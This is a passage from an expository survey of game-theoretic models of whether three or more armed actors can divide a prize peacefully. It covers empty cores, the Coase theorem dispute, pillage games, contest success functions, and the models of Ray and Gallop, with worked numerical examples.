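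Vohra and Ray prove that an efficient solution exists if all the actors together can secure at least as much as any two separate coalitions combined, and if each actor's relative bargaining power is the same in every coalition. These conditions are much weaker than the balanced-weights test.

The solution depends mainly on the ban on unequal offers. The actor with 0.2 could offer one of the others 0.5 and keep 0.3, which would be better for both. Under the core, this offer is enough to overturn the division, but the consistency rule forbids it. The solution therefore applies only if actors hold to a common sharing rule even when they would gain by breaking it, and an armed actor facing near-exclusion has an obvious motive to do so.

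The outcome can also be inefficient when a coalition's prospects depend on how outsiders organise. Vohra and Ray describe three countries that cut pollution for their common benefit. If the countries are identical, full cooperation is worth 10.39 in total, or 3.46 each, in the model's units. A country that leaves while the other two keep cooperating gets 3.50. The agreement cannot give all three that much, so it breaks down into a pair and a free rider, whose combined payoff is 9.27.

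An actor left without allies in a war usually suffers instead of free-riding. Vohra and Ray's model of a research race is closer to that case, because two firms that pool their efforts can overpower the third. An agreement among all three firms survives in the model, but if they have equal bargaining power, it must treat identical firms unequally.

### The dispute over the Coase theorem

Economists ran into the same problem in the 1980s while debating whether the Coase theorem holds for more than two parties. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen's *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981) gives a counterexample in which smoke from two factories, A and B, harms a laundry, C. Working alone, A earns $3,000, B earns $8,000 and C earns $24,000.

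| Who cooperates | Joint profit | Gain over working separately |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | $4,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | $4,000 |
| All three | $40,000 | $5,000 |

The most profitable arrangement is to close both factories and let the laundry earn $40,000. If the factories have a right to pollute, the laundry has to pay them to close. But satisfying every pair would take $41,000, half the sum of the pairs' joint profits, so the core is empty. Each pair can secure 0.8 of the total gain from cooperation, the same proportion as in Vohra and Ray's example.

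Guzzini and Palestrini (2009) explain in *The empty core in the Coase theorem* that the difficulty depends on the legal rights and disappears if the factories are liable for the harm. The factories cost the laundry $16,000 but can earn at most $15,000 together, so they close.

Suppose the laundry pays the factories, and the profits are $4,750 for A, $9,750 for B and $25,500 for C. B and C together have $35,250 but could make $36,000 by dealing only with each other. A can then lure B away from C, C can lure A away from B, and so on. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the result would be "endless recontracting".

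Coase (1981), in a comment, accepted the arithmetic of *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* but not its conclusion. If the pairs take turns and split each gain equally, average profits settle at about $4,333 for A, $9,333 for B and $25,333 for C. All three know they would do better under the agreement that closes the factories. Coase also found it odd that anyone could break these contracts at will. A normal contract could remove any gain from leaving by making A and B each pay C $10,000 per period if they reopened, and making C pay $20,000 to whichever factory it left out of a separate deal.

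Chander adds that the laundry is short-sighted in the recontracting story. In one version, it gives up $25,000 to get $26,000 in a deal with B, then is left with $24,000 when B defects to A.

Coase's penalties protect an agreement that all three firms have signed, but they don't stop two of the firms from signing a binding contract first. Jackson and Morelli found the same gap in court-enforced treaties. The penalties also work only if there is someone to collect them.

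Coase ended by calling for attention to a world where deals are costly to make, and some readers concluded that such costs would remove the problem of the empty core. Aivazian and Callen answered in 2003 that costs can make it worse. Guzzini and Palestrini show that the effect depends on how the cost of a contract grows with the number of signatories. If it grows more than proportionally, it reduces the value of three-way deals most, and the core is empty in more cases. If it grows in proportion, the core is empty in the same cases as before. A flat fee per contract helps because the parties to a three-way deal pay it only once between them. In the laundry example, a fee of $2,000 would be just enough to make a three-way agreement stable.

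Guzzini and Palestrini add a penalty for broken promises, with each breach making a firm's next deal more expensive. A large enough penalty stabilises a three-way agreement even without enforceable contracts. They caution that the firms may still never reach that agreement.

### Where the waste comes from

In the majority game, a pair can exclude the third actor and take the whole prize without loss. The theories' predictions differ more when fighting destroys part of the prize. Suppose any pair can still defeat the third actor but keeps only 0.8 of the prize, while a settlement among all three preserves the whole.

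| Theory | Shares if a pair keeps 1 | Shares if a pair keeps 0.8 | Result when a pair keeps 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric stable set | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | two equal shares of 0.4 to 0.5, with the rest for the third actor | partial or full exclusion |
| Baron and Ferejohn, patient actors | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.53, 0.27, 0 | exclusion and waste |
| Moldovanu | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | exclusion and waste |
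| Vohra and Ray | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | partial exclusion |
| Endless recontracting between pairs | 1/3 each on average | 0.27 each on average | cycling and waste |
| Coase's contract with penalties | any division that all three sign | any division that all three sign | neither |

Stable sets avoid waste by assumption, since von Neumann and Morgenstern considered only divisions of the whole prize. Baron and Ferejohn's rules allow waste because the proposer cares only about its own share. If a pair that excludes the third actor has 0.8 of the prize to divide, the proposer can keep 0.53 by giving its partner 0.27, but only 0.47 by giving both of the others 0.27 each. Patient proposers always choose a pair if it would have more than three quarters of the prize to divide, and always include everyone if it would have less than two thirds. In between, they sometimes do one and sometimes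 the other.

In both Moldovanu's model and the Baron–Ferejohn game, bargaining also stops as soon as two actors agree. If the pair can still settle with the third actor before attacking, the likely outcome is exclusion by threat, which wastes nothing. Hyndman and Ray's *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements* (2007) proves a general version of this result for contracts that stay binding unless every signatory agrees to change them. Bargaining always ends in an efficient outcome, even if the core is empty, as long as a coalition's worth does not depend on how outsiders organise. If it does, three actors can still reach an efficient outcome, but Hyndman and Ray found games with four actors in which waste persists from every starting point when strategies depend only on the current situation.

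## Models in which holding the prize adds to strength

The theories so far give each coalition a fixed worth, regardless of who holds the prize beforehand. In war, oil revenue buys weapons and captured land supplies recruits, so dividing the prize also divides strength. An actor with a large share may be able to fend off rivals who would defeat it if it had nothing. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) builds this into a model of anarchy called a pillage game, in which any coalition can take wealth from a weaker one, without losses and with certain success. What a coalition can secure therefore depends on how wealth is currently divided. Because there is no fixed v(S), the balanced-weights test cannot be applied, and a different test is required for the core.

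### The rules of pillage

A pillage game starts from a power function, a formula that derives each coalition's strength from its membership and its members' wealth. *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (2010) gives three conditions that the formula must meet:

- Adding members never makes a coalition weaker.
- Making some members richer and none poorer never makes a coalition weaker.
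- Making every member richer makes a coalition stronger.

One division of the prize replaces another if the actors who would gain from the change are together stronger than those who would lose, given what everyone holds before the change. Actors whose shares would stay the same take no side, and a tie leaves the existing division in place.

In Jordan's main example, "wealth is power", a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' shares. If three actors hold a third each, any two of them can rob the other. But if A and B hold half each, the division is in the core, because A and B are evenly matched and C, having no wealth, has no strength to add to either side. The core also contains the three divisions in which one actor holds everything.

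This game has exactly one stable set, consisting of the six divisions in the core and three more in which one actor holds half and the others a quarter each. The division (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is outside the core because A and B could rob C together. But A would gain only if its share rose above half, and it would then be stronger than B and C combined and could take everything. B does better to leave C alone, since C's quarter helps to restrain A. Jordan describes a stable set of this kind as a balance of power that arises within the game.

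Under a second formula, "strength in numbers", each member contributes its wealth plus a fixed amount v that nobody can take away. If v is greater than 1, the larger of two opposing coalitions always wins, and wealth matters only when the two are the same size. Jordan and Obadia (2015) call this the majority pillage game in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*. A coalition needs a majority only of the actors whose shares would change, not of all the actors.

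An actor that holds none of the prize can still help overturn a division of it. If v = 2 and A and B each hold half the prize, A and B have a strength of 2.5 each, while C has a strength of 2 despite holding nothing. B and C have a combined strength of 4.5 and can take everything from A, so the even split between A and B is not in the core.

### When no division is safe

The core of a pillage game is empty exactly when no actor who held the whole prize could keep it against all the others combined. If an actor could, the division that gives it the whole prize is in the core. If none could, consider any division and an actor who holds some of the prize. That actor is no stronger than it would be with the whole prize, and the others are no weaker than they would be with nothing, so they can combine and rob it. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three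 agent pillage games*, note that Jordan called the condition that no actor could keep the whole prize "no-tyranny".

*Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) gives the condition for an empty core when actors have unequal strength. Let A, B and C have fixed intrinsic strengths a ≥ b ≥ c, and let the whole prize add 1 to its holder's strength. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' intrinsic strengths and shares. If A holds the whole prize, its strength is a + 1, so B and C can rob it together if b + c is greater than a + 1. Neither B nor C could then keep the whole prize either, because each is intrinsically no stronger than A and would face opponents at least as strong as A's. The core is therefore empty exactly when b + c − a exceeds 1.

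| Intrinsic strengths of A, B and C | b + c − a | A with the whole prize, against B and C | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 3 against 4 | empty |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 against 1 | any one actor holds everything |
| 4, 2, 1.5 | −0.5 | 5 against 3.5 | A holds everything |
| 3, 2.5, 2 | 1.5 | 4 against 4.5 | empty |

If each actor has an intrinsic strength of 2, no share of the prize is large enough to protect its holder. If each has a strength of 0.5, an actor with more than three quarters of the prize can take the rest. At exactly three quarters its total strength is 1.25, the same as that of the other two together. The two cases differ only in scale, because intrinsic strength is measured in units of the strength that the whole prize confers. If the prize in the first case conferred four times as much strength, each actor's intrinsic strength would be 0.5, as in the second.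 A richer prize can therefore make an empty core non-empty, but the core then contains only divisions in which one actor has everything.

In the third case, B could not keep the whole prize, since it would have a strength of 3 against the others' combined 5.5. A could keep it, and can win it even when starting with none of it. If B and C hold half each, their combined strength is 4.5 against A's 4, so A can't rob both at once. But A can rob B alone, by 4 to 2.5, because C loses nothing and stays out. A then has 4.5 against their combined 4 and can take C's half as well.

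When holding the prize adds to strength, a core that was empty can also become nonempty. In the earlier weighted voting game, strengths of 4, 3 and 2 gave an empty core because any two actors could beat the third. In the pillage game, holding the whole prize raises A's strength from 4 to 5, which equals the combined strength of B and C. A can therefore keep everything, so the core is not empty.

Kerber and colleagues proved that, for three or more actors, the core can contain only two kinds of division: either one actor holds everything, or two actors hold everything between them in amounts that make them equally strong. The second kind is possible only if every other actor has no intrinsic strength. Armed actors normally have some strength of their own. If all of them do, every division in the core gives the whole prize to one actor, so a non-empty core is not a sign that they can share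 it.

That conclusion depends on allies being able to add their strengths together. Rowat and Kerber discuss a "champion" formula, in which a coalition is only as strong as its richest member. Two actors who each hold a third of the prize are then no stronger together than the remaining actor is alone, so the equal three-way division is in the core. If adding a member with any strength of its own always makes a coalition stronger, the equal division among three equal actors is not in the core.

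Larger groups are more likely to have an empty core. If n equal actors each have an intrinsic strength of v and holding the whole prize adds 1, the holder has v + 1 against the others' combined (n − 1)v. The core is empty when (n − 2)v exceeds 1, which requires a v above 1 for three actors but only above 0.1 for twelve. In a group of twelve, the other eleven can therefore overpower the holder even when the prize adds nearly ten times one actor's own strength.

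### Why only half-and-half splits remain

When the core is empty with three actors, any two of them can rob the third, however much each one holds. Kerber and colleagues show that the only possible stable set is then the familiar one, made up of the three divisions in which two actors hold half the prize each and the third holds nothing.

1. Take any two divisions in a stable set. If all three shares differed between them, two actors would prefer the same division and could impose it on the third. One actor must therefore have the same share in both.
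2. It follows that the set has at most three divisions. Either one actor's share is the same in all three, or each pair of divisions has a different actor in common.
3. If A's share were the same throughout, some division outside the set would give A slightly more and put B's share between two of its values inside the set. Going back to the set would benefit B or C but never both, and neither can beat two opponents alone.
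4. So each pair of divisions has a different actor in common. If everyone held something in one of these divisions, a small transfer from one actor to the other two would lead to a division that nothing in the set could overturn. Somebody must therefore get nothing in each division, and the shares then match up only if the other two actors get half each.

The classic majority game's other stable sets, which fix one actor's share, are not stable in the majority pillage game. Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015) explain why in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*. Suppose that C always gets 0.2. A change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) affects only A and B. In the classic game neither can defeat the other, so both divisions can belong to the same stable set. In the majority pillage game A is richer and can force the change, so a stable set cannot contain both. Because wealth breaks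 the tie, an analyst does not need to know which convention the actors follow.

### How much inequality the half-and-half splits can bear

When the core is empty, the half-and-half splits overturn every other division, as in the classic game, so they fail to form a stable set only if one split overturns another. In a move between two splits, an actor with nothing takes half from another actor, while the third keeps its half and stays out. A split is most vulnerable when A, the strongest, has nothing and C, the weakest, has half. C can defend its half if c + 1/2 is at least a. Theorem 2 of *Asymmetric majority pillage games* states that, when the core is empty, the three splits form a stable set exactly when a − c is at most 1/2.

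Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 2.4, 2.2 and 2, and holding the whole prize adds 1 to an actor's strength. The core is empty because B and C have a combined strength of 4.2, enough to take the prize from A even when A holds all of it and has 3.4. If C holds half the prize, its strength is 2.5, which is enough to hold off A, who has 2.4 without a share. The even splits between two actors therefore form the unique stable set.

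Strengths of 3, 2.5 and 2 also give an empty core, since b + c − a is 1.5, but no stable set exists because the gap between A and C is 1. If B and C hold half each, C has 2.5 against A's 3, and A takes C's half. Leaving this split out of the set doesn't help, because B and C would then have no division in the set on which to unite against A when A holds more than half.

As long as this solution holds, greater strength does not bring a larger share. If A, B and C have strengths of 2.4, 2.2 and 2, A gets either half the prize or nothing, just as C does. When A and B hold half each, their strengths rise to 2.9 and 2.7, so A could take more from B. As in the classic game, A holds back only because it foresees that B and C could then unite against it.

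The limit on inequality is also tight. Strengths of 20, 19 and 18 are proportionally close, but the gap of 2 between the strongest and weakest is four times the limit, so no stable set exists. If the prize adds little to the actors' existing strength, they must be almost exactly equal for the half-and-half prediction to hold.

Stable sets are also often missing when the core is not empty. Suppose again that three actors each have a strength of 0.5, and that A holds exactly 0.75 of the prize. A can't rob B and C together, but the richer of those two can rob the poorer until, for example, B holds 0.25 and C holds nothing. C then has nothing to defend, and A can take B's share by 1.25 to 0.75. A stable set would have to include (0.75, 0.25, 0), because only this division can rule out the less lopsided ones leading up to it. But A can overturn it by seizing the whole prize, so no stable set exists.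 The core still identifies the divisions that nobody can upset, but Kerber and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of stable sets leaves wide ranges of strengths without a testable prediction.

The outlook is more hopeful when only A has intrinsic strength. If that strength, a, is at least 1/3 but less than 1, there is a stable set that includes a division among all three actors. A gets less of the prize the stronger it is, because B and C need the extra wealth to hold it in check. At a = 1/3, each actor gets a third. At a = 0.5, A gets 0.25 and the others get 0.375 each, so A has a strength of 0.75, equal to that of B and C combined.

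### Equal actors and larger groups

Rowat and Kerber proved that the choice of power function, the formula that turns wealth into strength, makes no difference in three-actor pillage games with empty cores, as long as the function is anonymous. A power function is anonymous if a coalition's strength depends on how many members it has and what they hold, but not on who they are. In all such games, exactly the same divisions of the prize overturn one another.

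The winners and the unique stable set of half-and-half splits are the same whether strength rises in proportion to wealth, with its square root, or in sudden jumps, because only two kinds of contest can occur. When one actor faces another, the richer wins, because the two are otherwise identical. Two actors together beat one, because the core is empty.

When the core is not empty, the formula for a coalition's strength matters again because it changes the three-way divisions in the stable set. If strength is the sum of the members' wealth, one actor gets half and the others a quarter each. If it is the sum of the square roots of their wealth, one actor gets 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Under the square-root formula, the same wealth gives more strength when two actors share it than when one holds it all, so two poor actors can balance a much richer one.

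In the majority pillage game with an odd number of equal actors, Jordan and Obadia found only one stable set that treats all actors alike, and it is the same as in the classic majority game. In each division in the set, a bare majority shares the prize equally, so with five actors, three get a third each. With four actors, or any larger even number, no stable set treats all actors alike.

Unequal strengths can also produce several stable sets. Mackenzie and colleagues constructed a game in which one actor, with an intrinsic strength of 10, can rob the other three at every division but four. At those four, the weaker actors together exactly match its strength. The four divisions overturn one another in a cycle. Either of two pairs from the cycle forms a stable set when combined with the division in which the strong actor holds everything. A version with three strong and three weak actors has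 an empty core and again two stable sets, and a game with 31 actors can have as many as 1,024. The constructions are contrived, but they show that a unique stable set among three actors does not imply a unique one among many.

### Whether pillage can be free and certain

These models assume that pillage uses up no resources and that the stronger side always wins. Neither assumption holds in most wars. The theorists defend the models as descriptions of what happens when everybody knows who would win, so that the weaker side gives way without a fight. Rowat and Kerber cite merchant ships that surrender to pirates, and opponents of a new government who pay their taxes because its supporters are stronger. They concede that the word "pillage" may mislead, since it suggests encounters between strangers. In an earlier version of *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2019)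 add a government that shelves a bill it would lose and an employee who does not expose wrongdoing for fear of dismissal. In the 2023 version, they cite losing candidates whose concessions signal to their supporters not to start a civil war they would lose.

Rowat and Kerber also see an advantage in pillage games over models that specify who moves when. A pillage game needs no bargaining rules, which the actors may also fight over when no authority enforces them.

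The defence explains why a transfer may be peaceful, but the losses a fight would cause still affect the terms, even when both sides avoid fighting. In the earlier example of exclusion by threat, those potential losses allowed C to keep a small share, whereas C gets nothing in a pillage game. Among three equal actors, a loss equal to a third of the prize would make the equal division safe, as it does in the majority game.

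Even when actors can transfer wealth freely, the result may be inefficient. Jordan, in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, gives the example of a land reform that would raise total output. The landowners could in principle be compensated, but once they give up the land, they may no longer have the power to insist on compensation. Allies face a related problem because victory can change their relative strength. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, a dissertation, lets each actor's power change with the share it wins. It finds that coalitions may then not be self-enforcing unless the model restricts the possible levels of power or the kinds of coalition that can form.

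The assumption that the stronger side always wins is harder to defend than the assumption that the prize changes hands without loss, because it lets the slightest advantage in strength decide the whole contest. Kerber and colleagues observed in 2019 that work on pillage games had been entirely theoretical, so no data supported this rule. With strengths of 3, 2.5 and 2, the core is empty because holding the whole prize raises A's strength only to 4, while B and C together have 4.5. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to its strength, B and C would win only about 53 percent of the time, and A would have good reason to fight.

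## Models in which war is costly and uncertain

In a pillage game, the stronger side always wins and loses nothing by fighting. Real attackers are sometimes defeated, and even winners suffer losses, so a coalition must consider both its chance of winning and its likely losses before it fights to change how the prize is divided. Economists model the chance of winning with a contest success function, a formula that converts the two sides' strengths or efforts into probabilities of victory. Whether armed actors can share a prize peacefully depends heavily on how steeply a side's chance of winning rises with its strength.

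### How decisive strength is

Suppose that a coalition has a share s of everyone's combined strength and that all the outsiders unite against it. In the usual formula, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock (1980), the coalition's chance of winning is

p(s) = s^d / (s^d + (1 − s)^d).

The exponent d measures how decisive strength is. At d = 1, a coalition's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, so if three actors are equally strong, any two together beat the third two times in three. At d = 2, the same two-to-one advantage wins four times in five. As d rises further, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win, as in the majority game.

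If the winner takes the whole prize and war costs the coalition a fraction c of it, the coalition's worth is p(s) − c.

When d = 1, this worth is s − c, and dividing the prize in proportion to strength is always stable. Under that division, the members of any coalition together hold s, and fighting would leave them with at most s. This is true for any number of actors, however unequal their strength, even if c = 0.

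When d = 2 and three actors are equally strong, a pair has two thirds of the total strength, so its chance of beating the third is (4/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/5. A stable division exists only if a pair can secure at most two thirds of the prize, so the core is empty if war costs the pair less than 4/5 − 2/3 = 2/15, or about 0.13, of the prize.

| Decisiveness (d) | Chance that two of three equal actors win | Lowest war cost to the pair at which a stable division exists |
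|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.739 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.303 |
| very large | close to 1 | 0.333 |

Adding more actors changes these figures little. When the prize is divided in proportion to strength, a coalition gains by fighting only if p(s) exceeds s by more than the cost of war. At d = 2, this excess is largest, at 0.15, for a coalition with about 74 percent of the total strength. A war cost of 0.15 to every coalition therefore makes the division stable for any number of actors. With five equal actors, the required cost is 0.14, because four of them have 80 percent of the strength but would beat the fifth 94 percent of the time.

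If war is costless, three or more actors have a stable division only at d = 1. A stable division must give every coalition at least its chance of winning. Because a coalition's chance and its opponents' chance add up to one, each side must get exactly its chance. At d = 2, each of three equal actors has a 1/5 chance of winning alone against the other two, and each pair has a 4/5 chance. Giving each actor 1/5 would leave 2/5 of the prize unallocated and give each pair only 2/5, less than its chance of winning.

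When war has no cost, the core can be empty even if one actor is dominant. Suppose A has two thirds of the total strength, B two ninths and C one ninth. In the win-or-lose games described earlier, A would be a veto player and could keep everything. At d = 2, however, B and C together beat A one time in five, and the core is empty. A war cost of about 0.04 to each pair is enough to restore a stable division, whereas three equal actors require a cost of 0.13.

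These results assume that outsiders unite, that allies share their winnings as agreed, and that allies' strengths simply add up. If three of five equal actors attack the other two at d = 2, they win 69 percent of the time when the two outsiders unite. When the outsiders fight separately, the same formula applied to three sides gives the attackers an 82 percent chance of winning, and the war cost needed to deter them rises from 0.09 to 0.22. At d = 1, the attackers win 60 percent of the time whether or not the outsiders unite.

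Free-riding weakens an alliance and so makes it easier to deter. *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel 2004) models allies who pool their efforts in a winner-take-all contest, where each is tempted to leave the work to the others. If two equal allies fight with only one and a half times one actor's strength, their chance of winning at d = 2 falls from 80 to 69 percent, and a war cost of 0.03 is enough to deter them.

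Jackson and Morelli's example of three equal countries belongs near the bottom of the table, since any two can easily defeat the third at low cost. Their survey adds biased leaders and multilateral bargaining to Fearon's list of causes of war.

On this account, rational actors go to war only if at least one of them expects to gain from fighting and something prevents a bargain. With two actors, these conditions are separate, because a lower cost of war narrows the bargaining range without closing it. With three, a low enough cost can satisfy both conditions.

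Jackson and Morelli distinguish the causes of war because different causes lead to different kinds of war. A war that starts because one side misjudges the other's strength can end once the fighting reveals that strength, whereas a war that starts because no agreement is enforceable may last until one side wins or the balance of power shifts. They offer no general forecast for wars that start because every possible deal is blocked by some coalition, a subject they call relatively unexplored, but they attribute some civil wars in ethnically or religiously divided societies to this problem.

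### Small groups that fight above their size

*Multiple Threats to Peace* (Ray 2010) models a divided society in which the threat of war comes from small groups instead of large coalitions. The prize is divisible, like oil revenue. Everyone is fully informed, and society can commit to any system of payments. People differ in visible ways, such as class, region, religion or caste, and each of these markers can define a group able to fight. A group that goes to war faces everybody else, united behind the government.

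Take a group that makes up one fifth of the population.

1. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.
2. If the group wins, its members share the prize among a fifth of the population. If the others win, they share it among four fifths. Victory is therefore worth four times as much per head to the small group.
3. Effort becomes more expensive as people put in more of it. If the cost rises with the square of effort, a side's best effort per head rises with the square root of its winnings per head. Members of the small group therefore try twice as hard as their opponents.
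4. The small group supplies 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units of effort against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it wins one time in three.
5. When its chance of winning is p, each side spends effort worth p(1 − p)/2 of the prize. For the small group that is 0.111, which leaves it with an expected 0.333 − 0.111 = 0.222.

An equal division would give the group only 0.20, less than the 0.222 it expects from war, so it prefers to fight. The other four fifths of the population would receive 0.80 from an equal division but expect only 0.556 from war, so they would raise the group's share above 0.222 to avoid it. But if the society consists of five such groups, satisfying all of them takes 1.11 times the prize.

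| Equal groups | Chance that one group wins | What it expects from fighting | Equal share | Share of the prize that war must destroy to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.333 | none |
| 4 | 0.366 | 0.250 | 0.250 | none |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.100 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.111 | 0.050 | 55% |

Three equal groups can stay at peace because each would expect less from fighting than the third of the prize it already has. With quadratic effort costs, a group expects more from fighting than its proportional share if it makes up less than a quarter of the society. Ray proves that no peaceful division exists if every group is below that size and war destroys none of the prize. Destruction proportionally reduces what a group can expect from war. With five equal groups, losing a tenth of the prize lowers each group's expected payoff from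 0.222 of the prize to 0.20, which equals its share under an equal division. If war destroys more than that, all five groups do better under an equal division than by fighting.

Ray says that six separate groups, each with a tenth of the population, would be enough to make conflict inevitable. But six such groups would together ask for only 0.94 of the prize by the formula in the same paper, so it would take seven to make conflict inevitable.

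The chance of winning in this model follows the same contest formula as before, with population in place of strength and an exponent of 1/2. An exponent above 1 favours large coalitions, while one below 1 gives small groups a better chance than they would have in proportion to their size. The exponent depends on how fast the cost of effort rises. If it rises very steeply, both sides try about equally hard and the exponent approaches 1.

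Ray uses balanced weights to extend the result to groups defined by overlapping markers, so the same person may belong to a threatening region and a threatening caste. Ray gives India as an example of a society where many kinds of group have challenged the centre, including religious fundamentalists, class-based revolutionaries, castes, regions and farmers. The argument is strongest when the markers cut across one another. If instead the poor all live in the north and the rich in the south, payments that settle the class conflict also settle the regional one.

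Ray suggests that this may happen over time. A society might introduce land reform and progressive taxes to deal with class conflict, but the new arrangement might then give a religious group something to gain by fighting.

The model does not explain how people who share a marker become a fighting force. It assumes that every group can organise itself and make its members contribute, which is a strong assumption for a society with 20 groups. It also assumes that the opponents stay united, though Ray conjectures that letting them split up would not fundamentally change the results.

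### Prizes that a whole group enjoys

Ray reaches the opposite result for some public goods. Suppose the prize can only provide a good such as official status for a religion, which every member of one group enjoys in full and nobody else values. Victory is then worth as much per person in a large group as in a small one. If the opponents also have a good that they all value, people on both sides try equally hard, and a group with a fifth of the population wins only one time in five. After subtracting the cost of effort, each of its members expects 0.12 of the good's full value.

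Peace is worth much more, 0.80 per head, because society can provide the good that benefits four fifths of the population and compensate everybody else with money. Ray proves that a peaceful division always exists if the opponents of every possible group also form a group with a good of their own.

Without that condition, there may be no peaceful division. Suppose five equal groups each want a different good. If four of them defeat the fifth, they can provide only one of their four goods and must compensate the other three groups. Victory is therefore worth a quarter as much per head to them as to the fifth group, whose members again try twice as hard and win one time in three. Each member of the fifth group expects 0.222 of the good's value from fighting, compared with an average of 0.20 from peace. These are the same figures as for money, and again there is no peaceful division. Ray notes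 that a group has an advantage when its opponents are fragmented, but the condition rules out such fragmentation.

A peaceful settlement over public goods also requires people to accept money for what they give up. Ray doubts they would accept it for religion or political power. The model therefore points to lasting conflict over oil and jobs, where no set of payments satisfies everyone, and over religion, where people may refuse payment. Schools or clinics for particular groups should be easier to bargain over. Ray said the data needed to test this did not yet exist.

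Amartya Sen argued in 2006 that multiple identities make peace more durable because they give each person several perspectives. Ray agrees about conflicts over ideology, but thinks that multiple identities also give people more ways to organise a fight over money.

### Three states and one policy

In Gallop's model, three states disagree about a policy, which is a point on a line. Each state loses more the further the policy is from its ideal point, and loses a further amount if it fights. A mediator who wants only peace proposes a policy. Each state then accepts it or attacks one of the others, and if two states fight, the third can join. The winner sets the policy for all three, even if one stayed out. Chances of winning are proportional to strength, so d = 1.

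In the example from the first section, states 1, 2 and 3 have ideal points of 0, 0.1 and 1, strengths of 1, 3 and 1, and costs of fighting of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Two threats prevent a settlement.

- State 3 can attack state 1. Fighting is too expensive for state 2, so it stays out. The two belligerents are equally strong, which makes the expected policy 0.5. After allowing for its cost of 0.1, state 3 will accept nothing below 0.4.
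- State 1 can attack state 2. If state 3 stayed out, the expected policy would be 0.075, and state 1 would accept nothing above 0.175. But state 3 would join, which moves the expected policy to 0.26 and state 1's limit to 0.36.

These limits don't overlap, so there is a war whatever the mediator proposes. The prospect of state 3 joining makes state 1 more willing to compromise, but not enough to prevent war. It can prevent war in another of Gallop's cases, where the three states are equally strong, state 2's ideal point is 0.5 and fighting costs state 1 slightly more, at 0.125. The threat of intervention then raises state 1's limit from 0.375 to 0.625, and any policy between 0.4 and 0.625 keeps the peace.

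The war in the first case depends on state 1's threat to attack the state whose views are closest to its own. State 1 can make this threat because even defeat would leave the policy at 0.1. The threat works only because a war between two states also settles the policy for the third. If state 1 could fight only state 3, it would accept any policy up to 0.6, and a bargain would be possible.

War was also rare in Gallop's simulations, occurring in 75,051 of 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, costs and ideal points, or about 1.1 percent. It was generally more common when the ideal points were further apart and less common when strengths were more unequal. The percentage depends on the values Gallop chose, so it does not estimate how often real disputes lead to war.

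### Dividing a good in the same model

The three states in Gallop's model can always share a divisible good peacefully, assuming that two states at war fight only over what they hold themselves. One peaceful division gives each state a share of the good equal to its share of the total strength.

1. In a war among all three, a state's chance of winning everything equals the share it already has. It would pay the cost of fighting and gain nothing on average.
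2. In a war between two, each state's chance of winning, multiplied by their combined holdings, again equals its existing share. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, for example, the first two states hold 5/6 of the good between them. The first wins with probability 3/5 and so expects 1/2, exactly what it already has, minus the cost of war.

If the winner could also seize the third state's share, the third state would normally join the war to defend it. The attacker would then be in a war among all three, where it has nothing to gain.

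This is the earlier result for d = 1 in a different setting, and it fails if an alliance is stronger than the sum of its members' strengths. Gallop considers such a bonus in an extension of the policy model, where it reduces the risk of war by making intervention a stronger deterrent. With a divisible good, the same bonus can make peace impossible. Suppose three states each have a strength of 1, and an alliance adds 0.2 to each partner's strength and takes 0.4 from the third state's. A pair then wins four times in five, as at d = 2, and each partner expects 0.4 of the good before costs, compared with a third from an equal division. No division is stable if war costs each partner less than about 0.07.

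### Why Ray and Gallop disagree

Two differences between the models account for most of the disagreement over which kind of prize is dangerous.

When the prize is divisible, the result depends on whether strength responds to the stakes. Gallop's states have fixed strengths, while members of small groups in Ray's model try harder because each has more to win. If everyone in Ray's model made the same effort, a group with a fifth of the population would win one time in five. It could then expect at most a fifth of the prize from fighting, which an equal division already gives it. Ray's result therefore applies best to conflicts in which people can be mobilised, and Gallop's to conflicts decided by existing armies.

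For policies and public goods, the crucial difference is that Ray lets the parties pay one another, while Gallop's states can bargain only over the policy itself. Payments could prevent war in Gallop's first example. Suppose the policy is set at 0.1, and state 3 receives the equivalent of 0.1 from state 1 and 0.25 from state 2. State 3 then loses 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55, compared with 0.6 in a war. State 1 loses 0.2 instead of the 0.36 it would lose in a war, and state 2 loses 0.25 instead of about 0.7. All three prefer this deal to war, as long as they can trust one another to pay.

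### Models in which peace holds

Krainin (2014), in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, finds that three fully informed players who bargain only once always avoid war. The threat of war still influences who allies with whom. A stronger ally makes threats against the outsider more effective, but it also demands a larger share of what the alliance gains. Players prefer stronger partners (bandwagoning) if the first effect is larger, and weaker partners (balancing) if the second is. Krainin also finds that a stable state always exists under the model's assumptions.

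The core can be empty even when no war occurs, because a pair can threaten the third player and settle without fighting. If each pair among three equal players can secure 4/5 of a divisible prize, the core is empty under any bargaining procedure. A model that always has a stable state must therefore either limit what pairs can secure or count as stable some divisions that a pair could block.

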